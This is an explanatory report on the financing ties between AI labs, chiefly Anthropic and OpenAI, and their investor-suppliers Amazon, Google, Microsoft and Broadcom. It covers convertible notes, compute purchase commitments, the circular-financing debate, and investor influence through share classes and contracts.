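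The notes count as a debt until they convert. Anthropic can settle this debt by issuing a set number of shares, so it values the debt largely by what those shares are worth. When investors agree to a higher share price, the debt grows and Anthropic records the increase as a loss, although it pays no cash. Its other shareholders do lose value because Amazon will get valuable shares for very little money, but that happened when Anthropic agreed to the conversion price.

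The remaining $8.3 billion is a better measure of what Anthropic's business lost in those six months. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show a similar pattern, with an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. In another issue of the newsletter, Cape Fear Advisors attributes the gap of almost $40 billion to revaluing convertible and preferred instruments.

Amazon's reported gain and Anthropic's reported loss reflect the same rise in price, but they come mostly from different securities. Most of Amazon's $53.4 billion gain came from preferred stock, which Anthropic does not list among the causes of its loss. Anthropic's loss came largely from the notes, and Amazon recorded its matching gain on those outside its profit. The newsletter's description of the investor's gain as the issuer's loss is therefore right about economic value but not about the profit figures.

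This effect continues after the listing because Amazon still holds notes that convert into 1.55 billion shares. If Anthropic keeps valuing the notes the same way, each $1 rise in its share price will add about $1.5 billion to its reported loss, and each $1 fall will reduce the loss by the same amount.

### Comparing both sides of each relationship

Anthropic and many of its investors and suppliers file accounts with the same regulator, so outsiders can compare both sides' descriptions of a deal. In November 2026, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with everything its partners had filed in 2026. It counted each relationship separately, so Google's shares in Anthropic and its cloud contract with Anthropic count as two. It then checked whether each side named the other.

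| Who names the other company | Relationships | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave |

Anyone can repeat the count, but the result depends on what counts as a filing. Companies *furnish* some documents to the regulator, such as press releases about their results, without formally filing them, which generally exposes them to less legal liability. The newsletter found CoreWeave's relationship with Anthropic only in such releases and an investor presentation, and put it in the "neither" row. Microsoft announced its $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in a results release, yet the newsletter found no mention of Anthropic by name in Microsoft's 2026 filings. "Four of 18" therefore reflects only what companies put in their most formal documents, and the public knew about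 more of the relationships.

Regular reports contain even fewer names. Of the four partners, only Amazon named Anthropic in its latest one. Broadcom named Anthropic when it announced a deal in April, but called it "our customer" in its quarterly report. SpaceX called Anthropic "Customer B". Nscale had not yet published a regular report.

Partners seem more likely to name Anthropic when they depend on it for revenue. Cape Fear Advisors divided the yearly value of each supply contract by the partner's own revenue for seven companies. The ratio was 39% or more for Nscale, SpaceX, Akamai and Broadcom, all of which had named Anthropic in 2026. It was 4.1% for Alphabet and 2.1% for Microsoft, neither of which had named it. Amazon was the exception, since it named Anthropic even though its ratio was only 1.5%. Seven companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea of materiality,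 since a contract that would transform Akamai is a small part of Alphabet's business.

Amazon may name Anthropic because of the size of its investment, which equals about a third of its 2025 revenue. Alphabet is a poor test of this explanation because it doesn't publish the size of its Anthropic holding, saying only that its gains came "largely from a private company". Leaving a company unnamed in a filing doesn't necessarily break a rule, since each company judges for itself what is material.

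Anthropic's own prospectus has a similar gap. Companies must describe their dealings with major shareholders and other related parties, but Anthropic defines these parties by the voting securities they hold. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, so readers have to look for their dealings with Anthropic outside the related-party sections.

#### One set of notes, two values

Amazon held all of Anthropic's outstanding notes on September 30, 2026, and carried them as an asset worth $146.2 billion. Anthropic carried the same notes as a debt of $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less. The notes convert into about 1.84 billion shares, so Amazon's estimate works out to $79.44 a share and Anthropic's to $70.91. Anthropic's estimate was near the bottom of the $70 to $78 range it first proposed for its listing, and Amazon's was above the top.

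Some difference is normal because neither company could look up a price for the notes. Each had to estimate when Anthropic would list, at what price, and how much less a buyer would pay for notes that are hard to sell. Different models can also produce different values for the notes' protection against a collapse in the share price. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the issuer's valuation also reflects its own credit risk.

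These reasons don't fully explain the gap. Under US accounting rules, an issuer must value a debt as an investor holding it would, so the two figures should be close. A buyer's view of Anthropic's credit should also affect Amazon's figure. The two companies most likely expected different listing prices or applied different discounts, since a difference of only $8.53 a share produces the whole $15.7 billion gap. The newsletter found no explanation in the filings.

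The gap seems to have grown during 2026. After allowing for the notes that converted early in the year, Amazon's estimate rose by about $105 billion in nine months. Anthropic's charge for the notes over the same period was $94.3 billion. If these figures cover the same notes, the gap grew by about $11 billion.

Amazon's own figures contain a larger inconsistency. It valued its preferred stock at $56.40 a share and its notes at $79.44 a share, although both would convert into the same kind of share. The value of the stock was still close to the Series H price of $58.90 from the spring, whereas the value of the notes reflected Amazon's expectations about the listing. At $79.44 a share, the preferred stock would have been worth about $38 billion more, bringing the whole holding to about $276 billion.

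Anthropic listed seven weeks later at $83 a share, above both companies' estimates. The shares behind the notes were then worth about $153 billion, closer to Amazon's figure than to Anthropic's.

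## What the labs promise to spend with their investors

The labs also buy computing capacity from their investors, and the sums they have promised to spend are larger than the investments promised to them. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $276.2 billion with Amazon, Google and Microsoft by 2036, and it must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Since 2023, the three companies have agreed to invest up to about $81 billion in Anthropic, including money that still depends on conditions.

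### Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud providers

Anthropic gave the amounts in the amended prospectus it filed on November 2, 2026. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, divides each amount by the length of its contract to get a yearly average.

| Provider | Minimum | Period | Average per year | What lets Anthropic leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
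| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | A serious breach that Google does not fix |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | A serious breach that Amazon does not fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | A serious breach that Microsoft does not fix; also, block by block, capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |

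The Google and Amazon contracts contain a *true-up*, a clause that makes the customer pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. The invented lab from earlier promised to buy $30 billion of cloud services over ten years. If its product sold poorly and it used only $24 billion, a true-up would make it pay the other $6 billion for services it did not use. Anthropic's contracts allow some adjustments and exceptions, but Zinner notes that using less capacity than expected does not by itself release the company from the minimums.

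But the providers get paid only after they deliver the capacity. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. If Microsoft cannot deliver a block of capacity to Anthropic, Anthropic can cancel that block, which would reduce the $44.9 billion.

The minimums have only grown so far. Anthropic promised Microsoft $30 billion in November 2025. In a confidential draft of the prospectus, which Reuters described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, the minimums were $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $111.1 billion for Google. By November 2026 the Microsoft minimum had risen by $13.5 billion and the Google minimum by $10.2 billion. The Google minimum rose by almost $7 billion in the week between the public prospectus and its first amendment, so even a figure from the same autumn may be out of date.

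Anthropic told investors that it needs such contracts because future demand for AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Price is another reason. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on capacity rented at short notice, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company named this spending as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss, which followed a profit of $974 million the quarter before. A lab that doesn't commit years ahead avoids the risk of paying for idle machines, but it pays more for the machines it uses and may not find enough of them.

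### How the minimums fit into the $895.4 billion total

The three minimums make up 31% of the $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic reports. Nearly all of that total is for computing and infrastructure, but Anthropic could get out of some parts much more easily than others.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are its easiest to leave. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic cannot count on having the capacity through 2029. If Anthropic gave notice on both contracts as soon as those periods ended, it would owe at most about $22 billion for the months from December on, less than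 a fifth of the full amount.

By contrast, neither side can cancel the leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom unless the other defaults. These leases came to about $161.2 billion in the September draft. Adding the three cloud minimums gives about $437 billion of firm obligations. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable. The two figures probably cover mostly the same contracts, and they suggest that about half of the $895.4 billion is firm.

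Anthropic has also agreed to buy more capacity on Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on how much the suppliers deliver and at what price, but leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations. If the $895.4 billion also omits it, adding it brings the total to slightly more than $1 trillion.

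People who count at different dates, or include different contracts, therefore get very different totals.

| Total | Published | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $518 billion | September 2026 | Planned spending with six partners, from the confidential draft |
| Up to $750 billion | October 2026 | Cloud purchases and chip leases, as Fortune added them up |
| $895.4 billion | November 2, 2026 | Purchase commitments and leases, from the amended prospectus |
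| $671.5 billion | November 14, 2026 | Signed computing contracts in AIStockWire's tracker, at face value |

An earlier press report of a $200 billion, five-year deal with Google Cloud doesn't match any of Anthropic's figures. Zinner, who had cited that report, notes that it may have covered a different set of agreements.

#### Whether Anthropic can pay

Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. On that date, Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit. Together, these were enough to cover the $69.8 billion twice, before any money from its stock market listing.

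Savings cannot cover the payments due in later years, so revenue must. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, or 58% of its $17.0 billion revenue. To pay $69.8 billion at the same proportion, it would need about $120 billion of revenue over the year. Revenue growth of 25% a quarter would be enough. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, but the computing bill grew faster, by 77%.

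Anthropic's customers have made much weaker promises than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would shift some of the risk to them. In its prospectus, the company warned that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth to slow.

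### What OpenAI has promised Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know the size of its promises but little about the terms. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in contracts signed by OpenAI, most with no published cancellation terms. About $300 billion of that is promised to the cloud company Oracle, which is not among the four technology firms that have invested most in the labs.

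OpenAI's largest promise to an investor is the $250 billion it agreed to spend on Microsoft's Azure as part of its October 2025 reorganisation. AIStockWire attributes $248 billion of contracts with Amazon to OpenAI and Anthropic together. Subtracting Anthropic's $110.0 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI's commitment to Amazon's cloud. The tracker counts "up to" amounts in full, so OpenAI may have to pay less.

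Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, the first such figure it has published. According to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, this includes both Azure bills and payments under a revenue-sharing agreement, which gives Microsoft part of what OpenAI earns from its own products. Microsoft did not publish a breakdown.

The $24.1 billion was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue. Even if all of it went to Azure, OpenAI would need more than ten years to spend $250 billion at that rate. Meeting the commitment would therefore require OpenAI to use much more of Azure or the contract to run for a long time. OpenAI is also now freer to buy from other providers. Under terms the two companies revised in April 2026, Microsoft remains its main cloud provider, but OpenAI can offer its products on other firms' clouds, including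 Amazon's.

### Comparing the two kinds of promise

Amazon had paid Anthropic $18 billion by June 2026, and Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon in return, or $6.10 for every dollar paid. That falls to $3.30 if Amazon invests the full $33 billion. The April 2026 announcement promised at least $20 of purchases for each dollar Amazon invested that day, going by the sums in Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

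These ratios overstate how much of its investment Amazon would recover from the contract. Anthropic will pay over ten years, and money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in a year is worth about 91 cents today, and ten yearly payments of $11 billion are worth about $68 billion, or 3.8 times the $18 billion. The payments are also revenue, and Amazon has to buy chips, buildings and electricity to earn them. If it kept 30 cents of each dollar after those costs, the whole contract would leave it $33 billion, which is the most it may invest. Amazon would then recover its investment from the cloud contract and still own the shares.

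The same comparison gives quite different results for the other pairs.

| Investor and lab | Paid so far | Most the investor may pay | Lab's purchase commitment | Purchases per dollar of the maximum investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion | $33 billion | At least $110.0 billion | $3.30 |
| Google and Anthropic | $33 billion | $43 billion | At least $121.3 billion | $2.80 |
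| Microsoft and Anthropic | Not published | $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion | $9.00 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $15 billion | $50 billion | About $138 billion | $2.80 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.9 billion | $13 billion | $250 billion | $19.20 |

The last ratio is high partly because Microsoft had paid most of its $13 billion investment years before OpenAI signed the $250 billion contract, so the two sums were not a direct exchange.

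Anthropic's investors have promised to invest up to a certain amount, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least a certain amount with them. This matters most when business is bad. If Anthropic missed the revenue targets tied to Google's remaining investment, which it says it has exceeded in the past, it could have to wait for that money while still paying Google for machines it wasn't using.

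The contract terms make the investor's promise easier to escape than Anthropic's, but the investor is already rich, whereas Anthropic can keep its promise only by growing. As Zinner points out, a minimum spending commitment gives the provider a right to payment but doesn't guarantee that the lab will have the money. If the lab could not pay, the provider would probably renegotiate, because a lawsuit might destroy the lab and the value of the provider's own shares in it.

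Amazon has further protection because it buys from Anthropic as well as selling to it. If its remaining notes have not turned into shares when they fall due, Amazon can recover the money by *set-off*, which means withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

### Broadcom's notes, which pay rent with debt

Broadcom helps Google design TPUs, and Anthropic has agreed to lease equipment containing these chips from Broadcom for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. Reuters reported in KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* that Broadcom could finance about a third of this itself. "Lend" in the headline is slightly misleading, because Broadcom will not give Anthropic any money.

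Under the lease, Broadcom supplies equipment and a subsidiary of Anthropic owes it a fee each quarter. Anthropic can pay some of these fees with convertible notes, a form of debt, up to a total of $42 billion. Rijo quotes the contract's rule that no amount drawn on a note shall ever "be paid in cash".

The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash either. It is added to the debt each quarter and earns interest itself. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with a note and left it unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. Amazon's older notes carry no interest, but Amazon got conversion prices that later proved extremely valuable.

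These terms let Anthropic postpone rent at a high price, and it may never use them. Anthropic said in its filing that it did not expect to sell any of the notes before its listing, and the listing then raised far more than $42 billion. The $42 billion should not be counted in Anthropic's funding, because Anthropic has no right to receive it and can only use it against a bill from Broadcom.

Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and at the same time limit its use of the notes to pay them. It has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

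Broadcom gains a customer that can keep leasing when cash is short. It expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using its balance sheet this way and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". The notes are small compared with Broadcom's projected sales. Spread evenly over the five-year lease, $42 billion is $8.4 billion a year, or about 7% of the $115 billion in AI chip revenue Broadcom projects for fiscal 2027.

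### The labs' share of the cloud backlogs

A cloud provider's backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the provider has not yet earned. It usually appears in accounts as the "remaining performance obligation". Investors watch it closely because providers cite it to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

| Provider | Backlog | Contracts with the two labs | Labs' share, at most |
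| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Web Services | $578 billion (September 2026) | $248 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft, commercial customers | $678 billion (June 2026) | About $300 billion | 44% |

These shares are upper limits, because AIStockWire counts each contract at its full original value even though a backlog shrinks as the provider delivers, and because Anthropic made part of its promise to Microsoft after June. Sean estimates that Anthropic alone accounts for about 19% of the Amazon backlog.

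OpenAI probably explains most of the recent growth in Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft reported that its backlog rose 84% in the year to June 2026, an increase of about $310 billion. OpenAI signed its $250 billion Azure contract during that year, so the contract could account for up to four-fifths of the increase.

Google also reports a backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars but does not name Anthropic in it. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic's largest supply deals appear in the suppliers' filings only as part of such totals.

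The labs account for a much smaller share of current revenue. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year, about 6% of AWS's annualized third-quarter sales. A slowdown at one lab would therefore barely affect a provider's current sales, but it could remove a large part of the future revenue the provider is already building for.

### The dispute over circular financing

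Wall Street critics use "circular financing" for a broader complaint than the FTC staff's "circular spending". They argue that technology firms are buying their own revenue.

The accounting helps explain the complaint. Suppose the invented cloud firm pays its first $2 billion for shares, and the lab spends all of it to use the firm's machines, which cost the firm $1.2 billion to run.

| Item in the firm's accounts | Change after the whole circuit |
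| --- | --- |
| Cash | −$1.2 billion |
| Revenue | +$2.0 billion |
| Profit | +$0.8 billion |
| Investments | +$2.0 billion |

The firm has less cash than before but reports a profit, because buying shares is not an expense. In effect, it has given the lab computing that cost it $1.2 billion and received shares that it values at $2 billion. The profit is real if the shares are worth that much, but if the lab fails, the firm has to write them off and will have lost $1.2 billion overall. The argument is therefore about whether the lab can eventually earn enough from other customers to justify its share price.

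#### Do outside customers pay the labs?

In 2026 Anthropic could largely pay its computing suppliers from revenue, without help from investors. In the first nine months its revenue was $33.2 billion and its computing bill was roughly $19 billion, taking Zinner's figure of 55% of revenue for the first half and adding the third quarter. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching programme.

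The critics would have had a better case a year earlier, when Anthropic's computing bill was about twice its revenue and investors had to pay at least half of it. OpenAI was in a similar position, with revenue covering about 38% of its 2025 costs.

Some of Anthropic's revenue also comes from its own investors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Claude for internal use or for their products, and outside customers ultimately pay only for what these companies resell. Outside customers would cover the nine-month computing bill unless investors' purchases for internal use made up more than about $14 billion of Anthropic's revenue. That seems unlikely, because Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year.

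#### Do purchases exceed the investment?

Defenders of the deals can also argue that Amazon's investment, whether counted as $18 billion or $33 billion, is too small to buy $110 billion of revenue. But this compares money that investors have already paid with money that the labs have only promised. Most of Anthropic's payments to Amazon are years away, and Anthropic will make them only if it does well.

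Amazon paid Anthropic $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Google had most likely paid it about $20 billion by the summer. Together that is more than Anthropic's computing bill from all its suppliers for the nine months to September, so at least until then, the two investors had put in more than they could have got back that year. Much of their money seems to have stayed in Anthropic's bank account, since revenue covered its bills.

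Microsoft and OpenAI passed this test more clearly. The money Microsoft added to its investment between September 2025 and June 2026 equalled about 1% of its revenue from OpenAI over the full year, so Microsoft was plainly not paying for its own sales. OpenAI's other investors may have been paying for them, because OpenAI could not have met its bills from customers' money alone. Money may also move in a larger loop, since Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI rents machines from Microsoft, and Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips. Comparing one investor with one lab misses this loop, and outsiders cannot trace which investor's dollars paid which bill.

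Public shareholders supplied about three-quarters of the money that Anthropic raised at its November listing, and seven suppliers provided the rest. This weakens the claim that only suppliers' money keeps the labs in business. But like the suppliers' investment, the new shareholders' money is not revenue, so the listing doesn't settle whether the labs' customers will pay enough.

#### The risk of losing twice

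The evidence better supports the narrower criticism that an investor which is also a supplier can lose twice from one failure. In September Amazon carried its Anthropic holding on its books at more than twice what Anthropic has agreed to spend with it. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Amazon would have to mark down the holding just as it began to doubt a fifth of its cloud backlog. Robert Leitao, managing partner of the investment bank Rothschild & Co, described the wider risk to Reuters as "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

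Cloud providers could still resell the capacity or use it themselves. This would work well if one lab lost customers to the other, which would then need more machines, but badly if demand for AI fell overall. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of signed computing contracts in AIStockWire's tracker. The next largest buyers are Microsoft, with $70.9 billion, and Meta, with $65.2 billion, so no other customer in the tracker buys nearly enough to take over either lab's share.

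## What influence the investors gain

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's existing shares but cannot vote on who sits on its board. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors. Their votes alone give the investors almost no say.

An investor can also gain influence through contracts, which may give it rights over a lab's technology or limit where the lab can sell its products. And a lab may hesitate to oppose an investor that supplies its chips or brings in its customers. At both labs, the large cloud providers have gained much more influence in these ways than through votes.

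### Votes and board seats

Shareholders usually control a company by electing its directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Anthropic has separated this power from the ownership of its profits by issuing five classes of stock, which it describes in the third amendment to its prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
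| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, same as Class A |
| F | One share, owned by a company that the seven co-founders set up | 50.1% of all votes on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

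The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic and are tasked with holding the company to its public mission. If the board had seven seats, the trust would fill at least four. The founders could decide who filled the rest, because they hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Amazon and Google would have no vote on any seat.

The investors cannot easily get around these limits on their votes. If Amazon sold its shares, they would generally gain votes, but the buyer would get those votes. Even if Amazon and Google sold everything, the founders would keep their majority, because their single share always carries 50.1% of the total votes. Anthropic announced when the sale closed that all seven companies that bought stock alongside the public offering (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC) received Class N shares.

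According to Rijo, Anthropic's contracts strip employees of their voting stock if they join a competitor, so a rival cannot gain votes by hiring them. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have also irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

The founders and the trust could still disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Neither outcome would give a cloud provider any votes.

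Class N holders still have a few legal protections. For example, Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on charter changes that would harm that class in particular. This vote could help Amazon protect the value of its shares, but it would not let Amazon choose Anthropic's strategy.

Giving up votes also makes it easier for a cloud provider to keep the lab's losses out of its own accounts, and gives competition authorities less to object to. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997, when Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple stock. Apple agreed in the same deal to make Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers, so Microsoft got what it wanted through a contract rather than through votes.

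#### Microsoft's place at OpenAI

When the nonprofit's directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

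Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was credible because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the machines to run it, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. The employees' revolt probably mattered most, but the offer gave them another place to work.

After Altman's return, Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings and read board papers. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Since the October 2025 reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company in which Microsoft owns shares.

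Microsoft's use of the equity method for OpenAI reflects a position between a passive shareholder and an owner.

### What the contracts give

Before October 2025, OpenAI could not reorganise without Microsoft's agreement. This was probably the strongest right any of the investors had over a lab, and Microsoft could bargain with it. The resulting deal included the new stake and the Azure contract, and extended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products to 2032.

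In return, Microsoft gave up some of its exclusive position, which it had been losing gradually for most of that year.

| Date | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
| January 2025 | OpenAI may buy new capacity elsewhere, but Microsoft has the right to supply it first |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI agrees to run some of its services on Google's cloud |
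| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up its right to supply new capacity first, but keeps the exclusive right to offer other companies' developers access to OpenAI's models |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and Amazon announce their investment and cloud deal |
| April 2026 | Microsoft gives up its remaining exclusive rights |

Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing capacity became hard to sustain once OpenAI needed more than Microsoft wanted to build. Microsoft kept its separate exclusivity over sales for longer. That right determined where software companies could get OpenAI's models to put into their own products, and it had brought customers to Azure.

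OpenAI's February 2026 deal with Amazon called Microsoft's exclusive sales right into question. Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform businesses use to build and manage teams of AI agents, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action.

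Two months later, the two companies settled the matter by changing their contract. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly.

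Microsoft still has a good deal of influence. OpenAI says in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* that its products will appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Microsoft can also use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though others may now get similar licences. The licence does not let Microsoft tell OpenAI what to build, but it protects Microsoft if the two fall out, because Microsoft could go on using the models in its own software for years.

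OpenAI also keeps paying Microsoft part of its revenue until 2030. The percentage is unchanged, but the total is now capped and the payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, according to eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* (2026). Under the October 2025 terms, the payments would have ended once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. The fixed end date removes a source of conflict, because OpenAI would have saved money by reaching that point early and Microsoft would have had a reason to dispute it.

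Microsoft lost its exclusive rights in April 2026, although its stake in OpenAI did not change. The influence those rights gave came from a contract that OpenAI could renegotiate, and Microsoft's shares did not prevent it from doing so.

OpenAI no longer depends on one investor for all its distribution, but its contracts still include some exclusivity. Amazon, a second investor, has exclusivity for one product, Frontier.

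Anthropic has never given a cloud provider a position like the one Microsoft had with OpenAI. Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner in May 2026, according to the funding statement on GIC's website, but Google and Microsoft also sold Claude.

#### Information and consultation

An investor may also get the right to see a lab's financial reports or to be consulted before the lab makes a major decision. The FTC staff found such rights, to varying degrees, in the partnerships it studied. These rights are much weaker than a veto, but early knowledge of a competitor's plans is valuable to a company that builds its own models.

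A cloud provider can learn a lot about a lab even without such a right. It knows how much capacity the lab has rented and, if it resells the lab's models, what customers pay for them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms and could use what they learn about its operations in their own competing work. Lichtenberg names the competing products as Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models.

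### Dependence on chips and marketplaces

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors. Amazon and Google control the supply of their own chips and also need them for other purposes. Anthropic warns that the providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon has promised Trainium capacity to both Anthropic and a competitor it has invested in. If Amazon has too few working chips next year, it will have to choose which of the two to supply first.

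A contract limits a provider's influence. Amazon must deliver what it has sold, and it earns nothing from capacity it withholds. But it may still have some freedom over which data hall to finish first or how quickly to agree to a request for extra machines. Anthropic paid a high price for capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that this freedom can be worth a lot of money.

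#### Sales through the providers' marketplaces

The cloud providers also sell Claude to their own customers. A company that already uses Amazon's cloud can buy Claude in Amazon's marketplace and have it added to its usual bill, without a new contract and often without a new security review. Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. EconoTimes reports the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through such marketplaces.

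| Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | 48% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 44% |

The first-half figure comes from the October prospectus, as reported by EconoTimes. Together with Anthropic's revenue for each period, the last two rows imply that the marketplace share fell to about 40% in the third quarter. Marketplace sales grew to roughly $6.8 billion that quarter, compared with about $7.8 billion in the whole first half, but Anthropic's direct sales grew faster. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but the 48% in many reports is already out of date.

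In 2025 Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million to distribute $2.16 billion of sales, or 16 cents per dollar, according to a Reuters calculation cited in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The cost may have risen sharply. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that fees to these partners increased by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. On $7.8 billion of sales, that is at least 35 cents per dollar. Either the providers now keep a much larger share of the price, or the $2.7 billion includes payments for something other than marketplace sales.

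The share also depends on how Anthropic accounts for marketplace sales. It counts the full price a customer pays as revenue and the provider's fee as a cost, because it sets the price and delivers the service itself. Counting only what Anthropic keeps would lower the 2025 share from 47% to about 43%. OpenAI has complained to its investors that counting the full price inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

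Amazon and Google also collect payments from some of Anthropic's customers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two companies were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either company could delay payment to Anthropic even if the customer had paid on time.

#### How much the providers could do with this

PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, argues that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic would lose both revenue and a major shareholder's support. Either company could also harm Anthropic with smaller steps, such as making its own model the default choice or telling its sales staff to recommend that model first. Customers might not notice these steps, and Anthropic would find them hard to prove.

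But Amazon would also lose a lot by hurting Anthropic. If all its notes convert, it will have about 3.48 billion shares, so a 10% fall from the $83 listing price would cost it $29 billion on paper, about as much as its operating income for the third quarter. Amazon would need a very large increase in Nova sales to make up for that. Google has a smaller stake and a stronger competing model, so it is less clear whether Google would lose more than it gained by hurting Anthropic.

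If one cloud provider dropped Claude, Anthropic would keep some of its marketplace revenue, because some customers would buy directly and others could move to a rival cloud that still offered it. Anthropic's prospectus presents the marketplaces as an advantage that brings in customers the company could not easily reach alone. Anthropic's rapid growth since 2023 makes that believable, but when a company cannot replace a sales channel, the channel's owner can raise its fees.

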